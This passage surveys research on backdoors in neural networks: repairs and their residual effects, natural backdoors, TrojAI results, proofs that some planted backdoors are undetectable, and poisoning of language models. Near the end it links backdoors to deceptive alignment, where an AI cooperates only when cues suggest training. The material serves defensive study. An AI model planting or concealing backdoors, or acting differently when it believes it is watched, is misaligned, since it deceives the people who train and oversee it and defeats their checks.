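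In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) applied the repair to CIFAR-10 networks using 5% of the clean training data, or 2,500 images. The average success rate of seven attacks fell from 98.3% to 29.0%. The repair nearly stopped BadNets (2.0%) and WaNet (0.7%), but the blended overlay still worked 47.6% of the time and SSBA 70.8%.

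A defender who has reconstructed a trigger can train the network to ignore it. They stamp the reconstructed trigger on clean images, keep the correct labels, and fine-tune the network on a mix of stamped and unstamped images. A stamped frog is still labeled "frog", so each training step weakens the link between the trigger and the attacker's target label, such as "airplane".

Unlearning a backdoor with a reconstructed trigger works only as well as the reconstruction. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, unlearning with Neural Cleanse's trigger cut the success rate of BadNets to 2.0%. The success rates of the overlay, SSBA and WaNet attacks stayed at 97% or more, unchanged to two decimal places. Neural Cleanse presumably flagged no target label for these networks, so there was nothing to unlearn.

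*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* tested the best case, in which the defender has the real trigger. Five epochs of fine-tuning brought the success rates of most planted triggers close to chance and largely preserved accuracy. The exception was Input-Aware, whose triggers differ from image to image.

### Reconstructing the change in the representation

A defender can avoid searching for pixels by asking what the trigger does to the representation $h(x)$. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, look for the smallest vector $s_k$ that gives every clean image the label $k$ when they add it to the image's representation. With $w_k$ for the final layer's weights for class $k$, and the constants left out, they solve

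$$\min_{s_k}\tfrac12\lVert s_k\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)\cdot\big(h(x_i)+s_k\big)\ge0$$

for every image $i$ and every other class $j$. For each competing class, only the image that is hardest to move matters, so CIFAR-10 needs just nine constraints per label. The problem is convex, which means that a standard solver finds the best answer and cannot get stuck at a worse one.

The vector for the target label should be unusually short, just as its mask is unusually small in Neural Cleanse. Iwahana and colleagues express each length as a number of standard deviations from the mean. In a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor, the target label was at −2.35 and the next-lowest label was at −0.44. The lowest value in a clean network was −1.48. They classify a label as a target if its value is below −2.0 on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, or below −3.5 on Tiny ImageNet.

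For the target label $t$, the vector $s_t$ closely resembled the average change that the real trigger caused. The repair fine-tunes the network to give the correct label $y_i$ with and without that change:

$$\min_\theta\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta L\big(g(h(x_i)+s_t),y_i\big)\Big],$$

where $g$ is the final layer. This is trigger unlearning carried out in the representation.

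Iwahana and colleagues compared nine repairs, each with 5% of the clean training data. CLP, RNP and TSBD identify suspicious neurons, like the two pruning methods above. FT-SAM, SAU and FST are modified forms of fine-tuning. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, averaged over six attacks.

| Repair | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Traffic signs, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
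| None | 93.7% / 99.7% | 92.2% / 99.5% | 94.2% / 99.0% |
| Fine-Pruning | 93.5% / 19.6% | 91.4% / 13.6% | 94.8% / 65.4% |
| CLP | 75.7% / 29.3% | 50.4% / 9.8% | 80.8% / 52.0% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 89.9% / 49.3% | 33.8% / 25.0% | 84.2% / 59.4% |
| RNP | 93.6% / 62.7% | 57.6% / 41.0% | 87.6% / 14.5% |
| TSBD | 79.8% / 47.4% | 81.3% / 27.5% | 93.2% / 75.0% |
| FT-SAM | 92.9% / 2.0% | 90.3% / 6.5% | 94.6% / 34.1% |
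| SAU | 90.0% / 1.1% | 88.2% / 2.6% | 92.9% / 0.1% |
| FST | 93.4% / 39.9% | 91.6% / 21.5% | 89.7% / 35.5% |
| Latent change | 92.2% / 2.4% | 89.4% / 1.7% | 93.9% / 2.4% |

The new method's lead is smaller than Iwahana and colleagues suggest. On their combined score for accuracy and attack success, it came first on Tiny ImageNet and with ResNet-50, but FT-SAM was slightly better on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, as was SAU on traffic signs. SAU suppressed the attacks about as well as the new method throughout the table but reduced accuracy more. The new method also left BadNets with a 10.9% attack success rate on CIFAR-10, and it assumes there is only one target label.

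Earlier results carry over surprisingly poorly. Adversarial Neuron Pruning had five times as many CIFAR-10 images here as in Wu and Wang's tests, yet it left the blended overlay with an attack success rate of 91.1%, compared with 0.5% in theirs. Fine-Pruning left BadNets at 100%, compared with 5.3% in earlier tests. A defender with one network and an unknown trigger cannot tell which outcome applies.

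### What remains inside a repaired network

Zhu and colleagues devised a measure for the internal route. They select the channels that react most strongly to the planted trigger in the backdoored network $A$, then compare those channels' activations on triggered images in the repaired network $D$ and in a clean network $C$. If $S_l$ is the similarity in layer $l$, which is 1 for identical activations, the backdoor existence coefficient over $N$ layers is

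$$\mathrm{BEC}=\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_l(D,A)-S_l(C,A)}{1-S_l(C,A)}.$$

It is 0 for the clean network and 1 for the original backdoored one. A layer with a similarity of 0.8 for the repaired network and 0.3 for the clean one contributes 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

The coefficient stayed well above zero even after repairs that brought the attack success rate close to zero. It was lower for SAU and FT-SAM, and notably high for FST, which resets the final layer. FST seems to cut the connection between the trigger's features and the label while leaving the features in place.

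This matters if an altered trigger can activate what remains of the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues altered the planted triggers by at most 5% of the brightness range. On CIFAR-10, the altered triggers succeeded 85% to 98% of the time on average, depending on the repair. By this test, none of the six repairs removed the backdoor in the second sense. For most attacks, the coefficient correlated strongly with the altered triggers' success.

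### A backdoor region with many entrances

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* explains such results with a region in the space of representations. The planted trigger moves images into this region, where the final layer gives them the target label. The average movement defines a backdoor direction,

$$d=\frac{\bar h_{\text{trig}}-\bar h_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert\bar h_{\text{trig}}-\bar h_{\text{clean}}\rVert},$$

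where $\bar h_{\text{trig}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{clean}}$ are the average representations with and without the trigger. In a BadNets network, moving the representations of 100 clean images along $d$ raised the average probability of the target label from about 7% to about 90% after 60% of the trigger's usual distance.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, but these networks represent it with 512 numbers, which means many different pixel changes can move the representation in similar ways. An alternative trigger is a change that moves the representation as the planted trigger does but doesn't look like it. On this account, repair stops the planted trigger from moving representations far along $d$, but the final layer still gives the target label a large weight in that direction.

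The experiments cover ResNet-18 and VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with four attacks (BadNets, a blended overlay, WaNet and Input-Aware). Before repair, alternative triggers succeeded between 63% and 100% of the time. The next table gives success rates after two repairs of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where chance is about 10%. *BAN* includes a repair that fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons.

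| Attack | Planted trigger after *BAN* | Alternative triggers after *BAN* | Planted trigger after distillation | Alternative triggers after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blended overlay | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

These rates are below the "over 90%" in the study's introduction, but far above those of the planted triggers. The distillation test favored the defender because the teacher had trained on the whole clean dataset, and anyone with that much clean data could use the teacher itself.

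Unlearning alternative triggers by fine-tuning on them with correct labels did not help much either. Afterward, the same triggers still succeeded at least 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 for every attack except Input-Aware.

### Alternative triggers or ordinary adversarial perturbations

The alternative triggers could be ordinary adversarial examples, which would work just as well if nobody had planted a backdoor.

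Several details favour this objection. The study calculated each alternative trigger for a single image, whereas one BadNets stamp works on nearly all images. At one point it defines the backdoor region as every representation that receives the target label, which would include representations of real airplanes and of any successful adversarial example. An ordinary adversarial attack that aimed at the target label and used no information about the trigger also worked about as well as the alternative triggers. On BadNets networks before repair, this attack succeeded 98.2% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 34.5% on Tiny ImageNet. With the same limit on the size of the change, new alternative triggers succeeded 97.2% and 34.3% of the time on networks that had unlearned earlier alternative triggers.

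*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* replies that its alternative triggers move representations along $d$, as the planted trigger does. But the search for these triggers favours that direction, which partly explains the agreement. Any change that makes the model classify a frog as an airplane may also move the frog's representation along $d$, because $d$ points towards the target label. When an adversarial attack could produce any wrong label, it produced the target label less often than most others, so the backdoor had not made that label the easiest to reach.

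Researchers could settle much of this by training clean control networks from the same starting weights, repairing them in the same way, and searching for changes of the same size towards the same label. For clean networks, $d$ could be the direction from the average representation of the other classes to that of the target class. If the success rates matched those for repaired backdoored networks, alternative triggers would not be evidence of a surviving backdoor. The study tried only the planted trigger patterns on clean networks. Researchers could also run the same search towards the backdoored network's nine other labels, which would take less computation.

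In the nearest existing control, Zhu and colleagues also tested their altered triggers on clean networks. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the triggers succeeded 85.0% of the time on clean networks and 93.9% on repaired ones. On Tiny ImageNet the rates were 39.8% and 71.0%, and the averages over four set-ups were 61.7% and 79.3%. Repaired networks are therefore more vulnerable than clean ones, but most of the success on CIFAR-10 does not require a backdoor. The repair itself could cause some of the difference, since fine-tuning on few images may make a network more fragile. These triggers started from the planted one and used the same change on every image, so their success rates cannot simply be subtracted from those for alternative triggers.

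### TrojAI's mitigation rounds

TrojAI added repair to its competition in its second phase. NIST gave each team's software a network without revealing whether it had a backdoor, sometimes with a few example images. The software returned a repaired network, which could include extra steps for processing inputs. NIST then tested it on clean and triggered images and computed

$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{before}}},$$

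where ASR is the attack success rate and Acc the clean accuracy. A repair that cuts attack success from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 90% to 81% scores $0.8\times0.9=0.72$. For clean networks the first factor is 1.

In the June 2024 image round, simple weight pruning scored 0.52. Attacks still succeeded 24% of the time after pruning, and accuracy fell to 71% on backdoored networks and 51% on clean ones. Pruning every network as a precaution would therefore badly damage the clean ones. A method from the company SRI that rejects suspicious images scored 0.79. A related SRI method corrects the network's activations while it processes an image. Reese and colleagues give its score as 0.97 in one passage and 0.94 in another. With this method, attacks succeeded 7% of the time, and clean accuracy was 96% on backdoored networks and 98% on clean ones.

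The best of these scores thus came from a method that leaves the backdoor in the weights and compensates for it during use. SRI's method also needed many examples, learning from the 288 training networks of the September 2022 round and using 300 clean reference images. In a separate test, reference images from a different source raised the attack success rate from 18% to 29%.

Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor without harming normal performance is an unsolved scientific problem. They write that the repairs in the programme reduced the threat, but that defenders cannot be certain a repaired network is clean. A high Fidelity score cannot provide that certainty, because it measures only whether the planted trigger still works.

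## Whether a backdoor can be told apart from an ordinary feature

Most detectors look for a feature with unusual influence on the label, such as a stamp that outweighs a whole frog. Ordinary training data can give a feature that much influence too. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nobody can tell a planted trigger from such a feature without an assumption about the data or the attack. Their argument has four steps:

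1. Statistical methods for finding corrupted data rely on a known structure in the clean data, such as a roughly Gaussian distribution. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs.
2. An attacker can choose a trigger that looks like a natural feature, or use one that is already in the data.
3. The training set alone therefore does not determine which features are triggers, and every defence needs an assumption.
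4. A good assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, because an attack succeeds only if the network responds strongly to its trigger.

To detect a backdoor, a defender could look for structure in a network's representations, as spectral signatures do. This method assumes that training separates the representations of poisoned images from those of clean ones, which attacks such as Adap-Patch largely prevent.

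### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats, without changing the labels, to show that a trigger can look natural. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the network's predictions towards "cat". They also describe two triggers that require no change to the training set. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet network predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes a prediction of "deer" more likely.

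The tennis ball and the antlers are weaker examples than the hat. Antlers are part of a deer, and a photograph with a tennis ball in it shows a tennis ball, so the network may be giving an intended feature too much weight. A hat has nothing to do with being a cat, so it is a shortcut. But someone who saw only the training set would have no more reason to suspect the hat than to suspect a sofa that appears behind many real cats.

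The hat images also keep their correct labels. In a BadNets attack, each poisoned image contradicts its label, and a defender with a reasonably good classifier can search for such contradictions. A single wrong label could be an honest mistake, but a few hundred that share a stamp and a target label would be hard to explain as accidents. This is a strong reason to distinguish label-changing attacks from ordinary features, but it doesn't apply to clean-label poisoning, where every label is correct.

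### Information from outside the training set

Khaddaj and colleagues' argument does not rule out detecting backdoors when the defender has other information. That information can come from a small set of trusted clean images, and confusion training worked well with 250 to 2,000 of them.

Trusted images are less useful for deciding whether a rare feature is natural. If a harmless feature appears in one ordinary image in a thousand, the chance that 250 trusted images contain no example of it is $0.999^{250}$, or about 78%. With 2,000 images it is still 14%. A feature missing from the trusted set may therefore be a trigger or just uncommon. A common natural feature such as the tennis ball would appear in the trusted set, which would show that nobody planted it but not that it is safe.

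Records of where the data came from add information that the pixels and labels lack. If every image with a certain mark came from one contributor, a defender can exclude that contributor's images. The mark still doesn't prove an attack, since an honest photographer may sign every picture. Reese and colleagues recommend careful data sourcing and checks on a model's origin, but only alongside input filtering and monitoring. People who download a trained network rarely have such records.

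Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by the assumption each one makes, and describe how it can fail:

- Some assume that poisoned and clean images have separate representations. An attacker who knows this can make the representations overlap.
- Some assume that the trigger is small or has a certain shape. The hat is a counterexample.
- Some assume that poisoned images do not help a network classify clean ones. Clean-label images can help.
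- Some assume that widespread features are enough for good accuracy. These defences can guarantee that a limited number of poisoned images will not change a prediction, but many useful features occur in only a few images, so the guarantee covers few poisoned images unless accuracy drops.

### Measuring the strength of a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature $\phi$ as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as "contains cat ears" or "has a red square". Let $S$ be the training set and $S'$ a random subset of it. For an image $z$ outside $S'$, let $f(z;S')$ be the lead of $z$'s attached label over the highest-scoring other label in a network trained on $S'$. The average lead on images with the feature, when $k$ images in the subset have it, is

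$$g_\phi(k)=\mathbb E\big[f(z;S')\,\big|\,k\text{ images in }S'\text{ have }\phi,\ z\notin S'\big],$$

and the strength of the feature is the gain from one more such image:

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

Adding a training picture of a rare dog breed helps a network recognise that breed, so the breed is a strong feature, while adding one with sky in it changes little.

Suppose the trigger $\phi_p$ is on $p$ training images and each subset holds a share $\alpha$ of the training set. The assumption is that, for some $\delta>0$ and every other feature $\phi$ that also occurs on $p$ images,

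$$s_{\phi_p}(\alpha p)\ \ge\ \delta+s_\phi(\alpha p).$$

The reasoning is that a network trained without poisoned images rarely labels a stamped frog "airplane", while a successfully poisoned network often does. The average lead must therefore rise steeply somewhere between $k=0$ and $k=p$, but not necessarily at $k=\alpha p$, where the method measures it.

A defender cannot compute $s_\phi$ for every possible feature. Khaddaj and colleagues instead estimate how much each training image affects the network's output on each other image. They train 100,000 small networks (ResNet-9) on random halves of CIFAR-10 and fit a weight vector $w_z$ for each image $z$, so that adding up the weights of the images in $S'$ approximates $f(z;S')$. These linear approximations are called datamodels. They prove that the strength of a feature is then approximately

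$$s_\phi(\alpha p)\approx\frac1p\sum_{z\text{ has }\phi}\Big(\text{mean of }w_z\text{ over images with }\phi\;-\;\text{mean of }w_z\text{ over the rest}\Big).$$

For example, if each stamped image raises the lead on another stamped image by 0.020 on average, and each unstamped image raises it by 0.001, the strength is 0.019. Finding the poisoned images then means searching for the group whose members raise one another's leads the most. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that this group is exactly the set of poisoned images if the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough margin and the linear approximation is accurate enough.

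The defender does not know $p$, so the method tries ten group sizes from 10 to 5,120. An exact search is too slow, so for each size the method starts from 1,000 random groups and improves them by swapping images in and out. Images that often end up in the final groups score highly. The defender deletes the top-scoring 10% of images and retrains. Training the 100,000 networks took about a day on 16 graphics processors.

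### Results and weak points

The next table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10. ISPL, a 2021 defence, assumes that poisoned images do not help a network classify clean ones. "Altered" means the attacker made the images harder to recognise before stamping the trigger on them, as Turner and colleagues did.

| Attack, share poisoned | No defence | Spectral signatures | ISPL | Strongest feature |
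|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed labels, first trigger, 1.5% | 87.9% | 73.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Changed labels, first trigger, 5% | 96.4% | 95.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Changed labels, second trigger, 1.5% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Changed labels, second trigger, 5% | 99.2% | 95.9% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Clean-label, altered, 1.5% | 15.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Clean-label, altered, 5% | 58.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
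| Clean-label, unaltered, 5% | 26.1% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| Clean-label, unaltered, 10% | 50.6% | 24.7% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

ISPL did slightly better than the strongest-feature method in the first six tests and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, compared with 1.6 to 3.3 points. It did much worse in the last two. Unaltered, correctly labelled airplanes help a network recognise airplanes, so ISPL's assumption fails in those tests. The altered images probably help much less, which would explain why ISPL worked on them even though their labels were also correct.

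The second test exposed the gap in the reasoning about steep rises. Half of the training set contained enough poisoned images for the network to learn the trigger fully, so adding one more made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was therefore close to zero, and the AUROC for separating poisoned from clean images was 0.61. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained on 30% of the data instead of 50%, the AUROC rose to 0.99. They found the problem by plotting the strength of the known trigger, which a real defender could not do without knowing the trigger. A defender could try several subset sizes, but each would require training another 100,000 networks.

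Those AUROC figures also only partly test the assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues calculated them using the true list of poisoned images, so the figures show that poisoned images help one another, but not whether another group of the same size does so more. The search without that list is better evidence, and its AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.96.

An attacker can use any feature that works, even if it isn't the strongest. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to look for the weaker one first. This makes sense if the aim is to find everything an attacker could exploit, but if the aim is to remove the planted trigger, deleting pictures of a rare dog breed is a failure. None of the eight tests used an unpoisoned training set, from which the method would still delete 10% of the images.

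### Natural backdoors in published networks

Tao, Wang and colleagues, in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched for natural backdoors in 56 networks that they had downloaded from the internet. Forty were image classifiers, half for ImageNet and half for CIFAR-10. They counted a pattern as a natural backdoor if it met four conditions:

- the network is accurate on ordinary inputs;
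- the pattern makes it give an intended wrong label;
- the same change works on most of the inputs that the attacker wants to alter;
- a person would still assign the original label.

A search for triggers of the same forms as those in 20 published attacks, such as patches, warps and colour filters, found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every network. Scanners built for planted backdoors found at most 65.

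One of the 315 was a patch that made a VGG16 network for ImageNet assign the same label to 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images. It covered 0.9% of the image, or about 22 by 22 pixels of 224 by 224. A planted patch that Tao and colleagues used for comparison covered 4.6%. By size alone, the natural trigger would be harder to notice.

The gap between 315 and 65 probably has two causes. Tao and colleagues searched for many forms of trigger, whereas a scanner such as Neural Cleanse searches only for a patch. Neural Cleanse's outlier test can also fail when many labels have natural backdoors, just as it does when backdoors are planted for several target labels.

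Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, and less to the architecture and the training procedure. They could remove the ones they studied by retraining the networks against the triggers they found, which lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

### Clean networks that detectors misjudged

TrojAI's test team took each team's best detector and listed the clean networks that at least half of these detectors mistook for backdoored ones. In the first four rounds, all on image classifiers, they listed 7 of 50 clean networks, 2 of 72, 11 of 144 and 6 of 144.

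Most of the six networks from the fourth round had undergone adversarial training with the largest permitted image changes. This is surprising if the false alarms came from natural weaknesses, because adversarial training is meant to reduce them. The training may instead have changed the networks in ways that triggered the false alarms. However, many other networks with equally strong adversarial training did not cause false alarms, and six networks are too few to establish a cause.

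The team then searched for patches on the September 2022 traffic-sign networks. The most relevant patches covered 5–15% of the sign, like the planted triggers. The backdoored networks initially had more highly effective patches than the clean ones, but many of these were rediscoveries of the planted backdoor. Among patches with a success rate above 80% whose source class had a planted trigger, 73% produced the same target label as that trigger. After the team excluded patches that shared a source or target label with a planted trigger, success rates were similar for clean and backdoored networks.

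Larger patches worked well on clean networks too, probably because a large enough patch becomes the most prominent sign in the picture. The pattern also mattered, since black squares and random noise in the background had no effect at any size, and unfamiliar signs there worked much less well than optimised patches.

Reese and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses of clean networks are less severe than planted triggers, which almost always worked, and that these weaknesses did not distort the competition's scores. They prefer the term "natural vulnerability" to "trojan", which implies intent. They also hypothesise that clean networks with more of these weaknesses cause more false alarms, but leave the direct test to future work.

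Their conclusion seems to conflict with that of Tao and colleagues, who found natural triggers smaller than planted ones, but the searches differed in important ways. Reese and colleagues looked for one form of patch in networks trained to resist adversarial examples, while Tao and colleagues looked for many forms of trigger in ordinary downloaded networks. Neither result shows how common natural backdoors are in small networks in general.

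### A false alarm or a real fault

A natural backdoor is a false alarm for a defender checking whether someone tampered with a network, since it gives no reason to distrust the supplier. It is a real fault if the defender wants to know whether a reusable patch can control the network's answer, and an attacker who has the network can exploit it without poisoning anything.

Planted and natural backdoors still differ in what the attacker needs. An attacker who planted a trigger never needs to see the finished network. An attacker who wants a natural trigger has to search for one, and Tao and colleagues assume that this attacker has the network and a few sample inputs. Keeping the weights secret therefore makes a natural backdoor harder to exploit, but does not stop an attacker who knows a planted trigger.

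If a detector reports a trigger pattern in a clean network, that should count against it in a test of whether it recognises poisoning, as in TrojAI. The network's owner should still check how often the pattern changes the prediction on new images, and whether a person would give the altered images their original labels. If the pattern works reliably, the network needs repair whether or not it was poisoned.

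### Using one method for both problems

Since a trigger is a feature, a method for finding triggers might also find ordinary features. The evidence for this is mixed. Tao and colleagues' scan shows that searching for a small, reusable change works on natural backdoors, but existing scanners found few of them, which shows that their detection rules often fail on natural backdoors.

Some improvements in backdoor detection should make detectors worse at finding natural shortcuts. Class subspace orthogonalisation steers the search away from a class's ordinary features, and so also from natural backdoors made of them. Confusion training has a similar limit. If the trusted images of cows show them on grass, training on those images with random labels removes what the network learned about grass as well as cows, so the detector cannot find the shortcut.

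Transfer in the other direction depends on knowing what to look for. Reese and colleagues propose a test for natural vulnerabilities that uses recorded attributes of each image. For images of class $y$ and an attribute $Z$, such as the time of day, they compare the error rates

$$\Pr[\text{error}\mid Z=z,\,Y=y]-\Pr[\text{error}\mid Z=z',\,Y=y]$$

and divide the difference by its standard error. In a classifier for satellite photographs, errors on military facilities between 8:00 and 9:00 differed from errors at other times by 14.3 standard errors. They had tried many time windows and kept the largest difference, which exaggerates the score, though chance alone is unlikely to produce one so large. The method treats the attributes as independent, so the hour could be standing in for something else, such as the location. It would also miss a BadNets stamp, because no attribute in the dataset's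 records would describe it.

Repair methods may transfer between backdoors and natural shortcuts more easily than detection methods do. Once a defender has a pattern that changes the label, they can train the network to ignore it in the same way whether or not an attacker planted it. Natural shortcuts can be harder to remove when they have replaced the intended features, as the red square did in Bacha and George's sheep network.

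### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

The arguments so far rest on examples and experiments. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no efficient algorithm can distinguish a network that contains one from an honestly trained network. In their setting, a client pays a dishonest trainer for a network with two labels. The trainer keeps a secret key that can turn any input into a slightly different one that the network gives the opposite label.

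The first theorem concerns a client who can send inputs to the network but not inspect it. It assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The trainer adds a circuit that reads one part of each input as a message and another as its digital signature, and changes the label if the signature is valid. Anyone without the secret key would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. This works with every training procedure, and seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones.

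The second theorem holds even if the client has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain networks. One has a single hidden layer of cosines:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\Big).$$

An honest trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ at random and trains only the weights $w_i$. A dishonest trainer draws vectors that look random but have a hidden regularity. In outline, the trainer chooses them so that every $g_i\cdot s$ is close to a whole number plus one half, for some secret vector $s$. Adding $s$ to an input shifts every angle by about half a turn, which changes the sign of every cosine and therefore of the answer. Finding the regularity would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. The backdoor is easy to copy, though, because subtracting an original input from its triggered version reveals $s$.

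In both constructions the attacker controls more than the training data. One adds a circuit to the network, while the other tampers with the random numbers and trains on unaltered data. The second proof also does not cover networks in which every layer is trained, as in most small-model experiments. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoning the data would probably not give an undetectable backdoor, because of spectral signatures. Attacks that mix the representations weaken that argument, but evading known detectors does not prove that every efficient detector fails.

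They also prove that averaging a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of an input can neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. The defender must know how large the trigger's change to the input can be, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate.

### Detecting a trigger at run time

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task, which is to judge one input at a time. They define a game over a class $\mathcal F$ of functions with two possible outputs:

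1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal F$.
2. Chance selects a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal F$ that gives the wrong answer on $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and has to say which.

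The defender sees the whole function and can use it to label more inputs. The trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it might make a backdoor look identical to an ordinary feature.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\Big),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor and $d$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal F$, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender learns a new function from a small sample of labelled inputs. The sample probably contains none of the few inputs on which $f^*$ is wrong, so the new function tends to agree with $f$. If a majority vote of several such functions contradicts the label of the given input, the defender rejects it.

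When the defender must be efficient, whether it can detect a backdoor depends on the function class $\mathcal F$. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in $\mathcal F$ from examples, an efficient defence exists for small enough $\varepsilon$. However, some classes have an efficient defence but can't be learned efficiently. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to check the depth of the leaf the input reaches, because an exception that affects few inputs needs a deep branch. This check takes no longer than running the tree and involves no learning.

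If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two equally large programs with the same behaviour. The attacker can use it to hide a single wrong answer in the code.

These results do not transfer directly to a poisoned image classifier. A BadNets attacker chooses the stamp, whereas the trigger in the game is random. The attacker in the game can also write $f^*$ directly, while a poisoner has to accept whatever training produces. The proof also needs a very small $\varepsilon$, since it guarantees a winning chance of at least $1-15d\varepsilon$. If $d$ were 280,000, the number of weights in the MNIST network of Gu and colleagues, this guarantee would beat guessing only if $f$ and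 $f^*$ differed on fewer than about one input in eight million. A backdoor that lowers clean accuracy by one percentage point changes the answer on at least one ordinary image in a hundred.

Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors because backdoors resemble deceptive alignment, in which an advanced AI learns to cooperate only when subtle cues suggest that it is in training. They note, however, that deceptive alignment has no equivalent of the random trigger. They also find learning-based defences against it unsatisfying, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They are more hopeful about defences that examine how a function reaches its answer, as with the decision trees, but have few examples.

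### Backdoors planted only through labels

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, deals with data poisoning itself. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if an input carries the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker's training data reveal $V$ only through the labels, in a sample $S$ of pairs $(x_i,V(x_i))$. If training on $S$ plants a working backdoor, then checking whether the backdoor fires,

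$$h(x)=B\big(\operatorname{Train}(S),x\big),$$

where $B$ is 1 if it fires, is itself a way of recognising triggers. It makes exactly as many mistakes as the backdoor does. A defender with an equally large labelled sample can run the same training and get an equally good trigger recogniser. Data poisoning of this kind therefore cannot plant a trigger rule that is easy for the attacker to install but too hard for the defender to learn.

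Kaneko tested this on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With an easily learned secret rule and 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's backdoor distinguished triggers from other inputs with 0.86 to 0.94 accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction reached 0.85 to 0.93. With a hard-to-learn rule, both stayed at about 0.5, which is chance.

The theorem covers attacks that change labels, and assumes that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs used to test the backdoor. It excludes images optimised to carry hidden information about the trigger. The defender also needs examples already sorted into triggered and ordinary ones. Someone with a poisoned copy of CIFAR-10 does not know which images are the attacker's, and anyone who did know could delete them. Kaneko states that the results concern reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor. For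 a defender who has only the mixed training set, the closest guarantee is one proved by Khaddaj and colleagues, which holds only if the trigger is the strongest feature.
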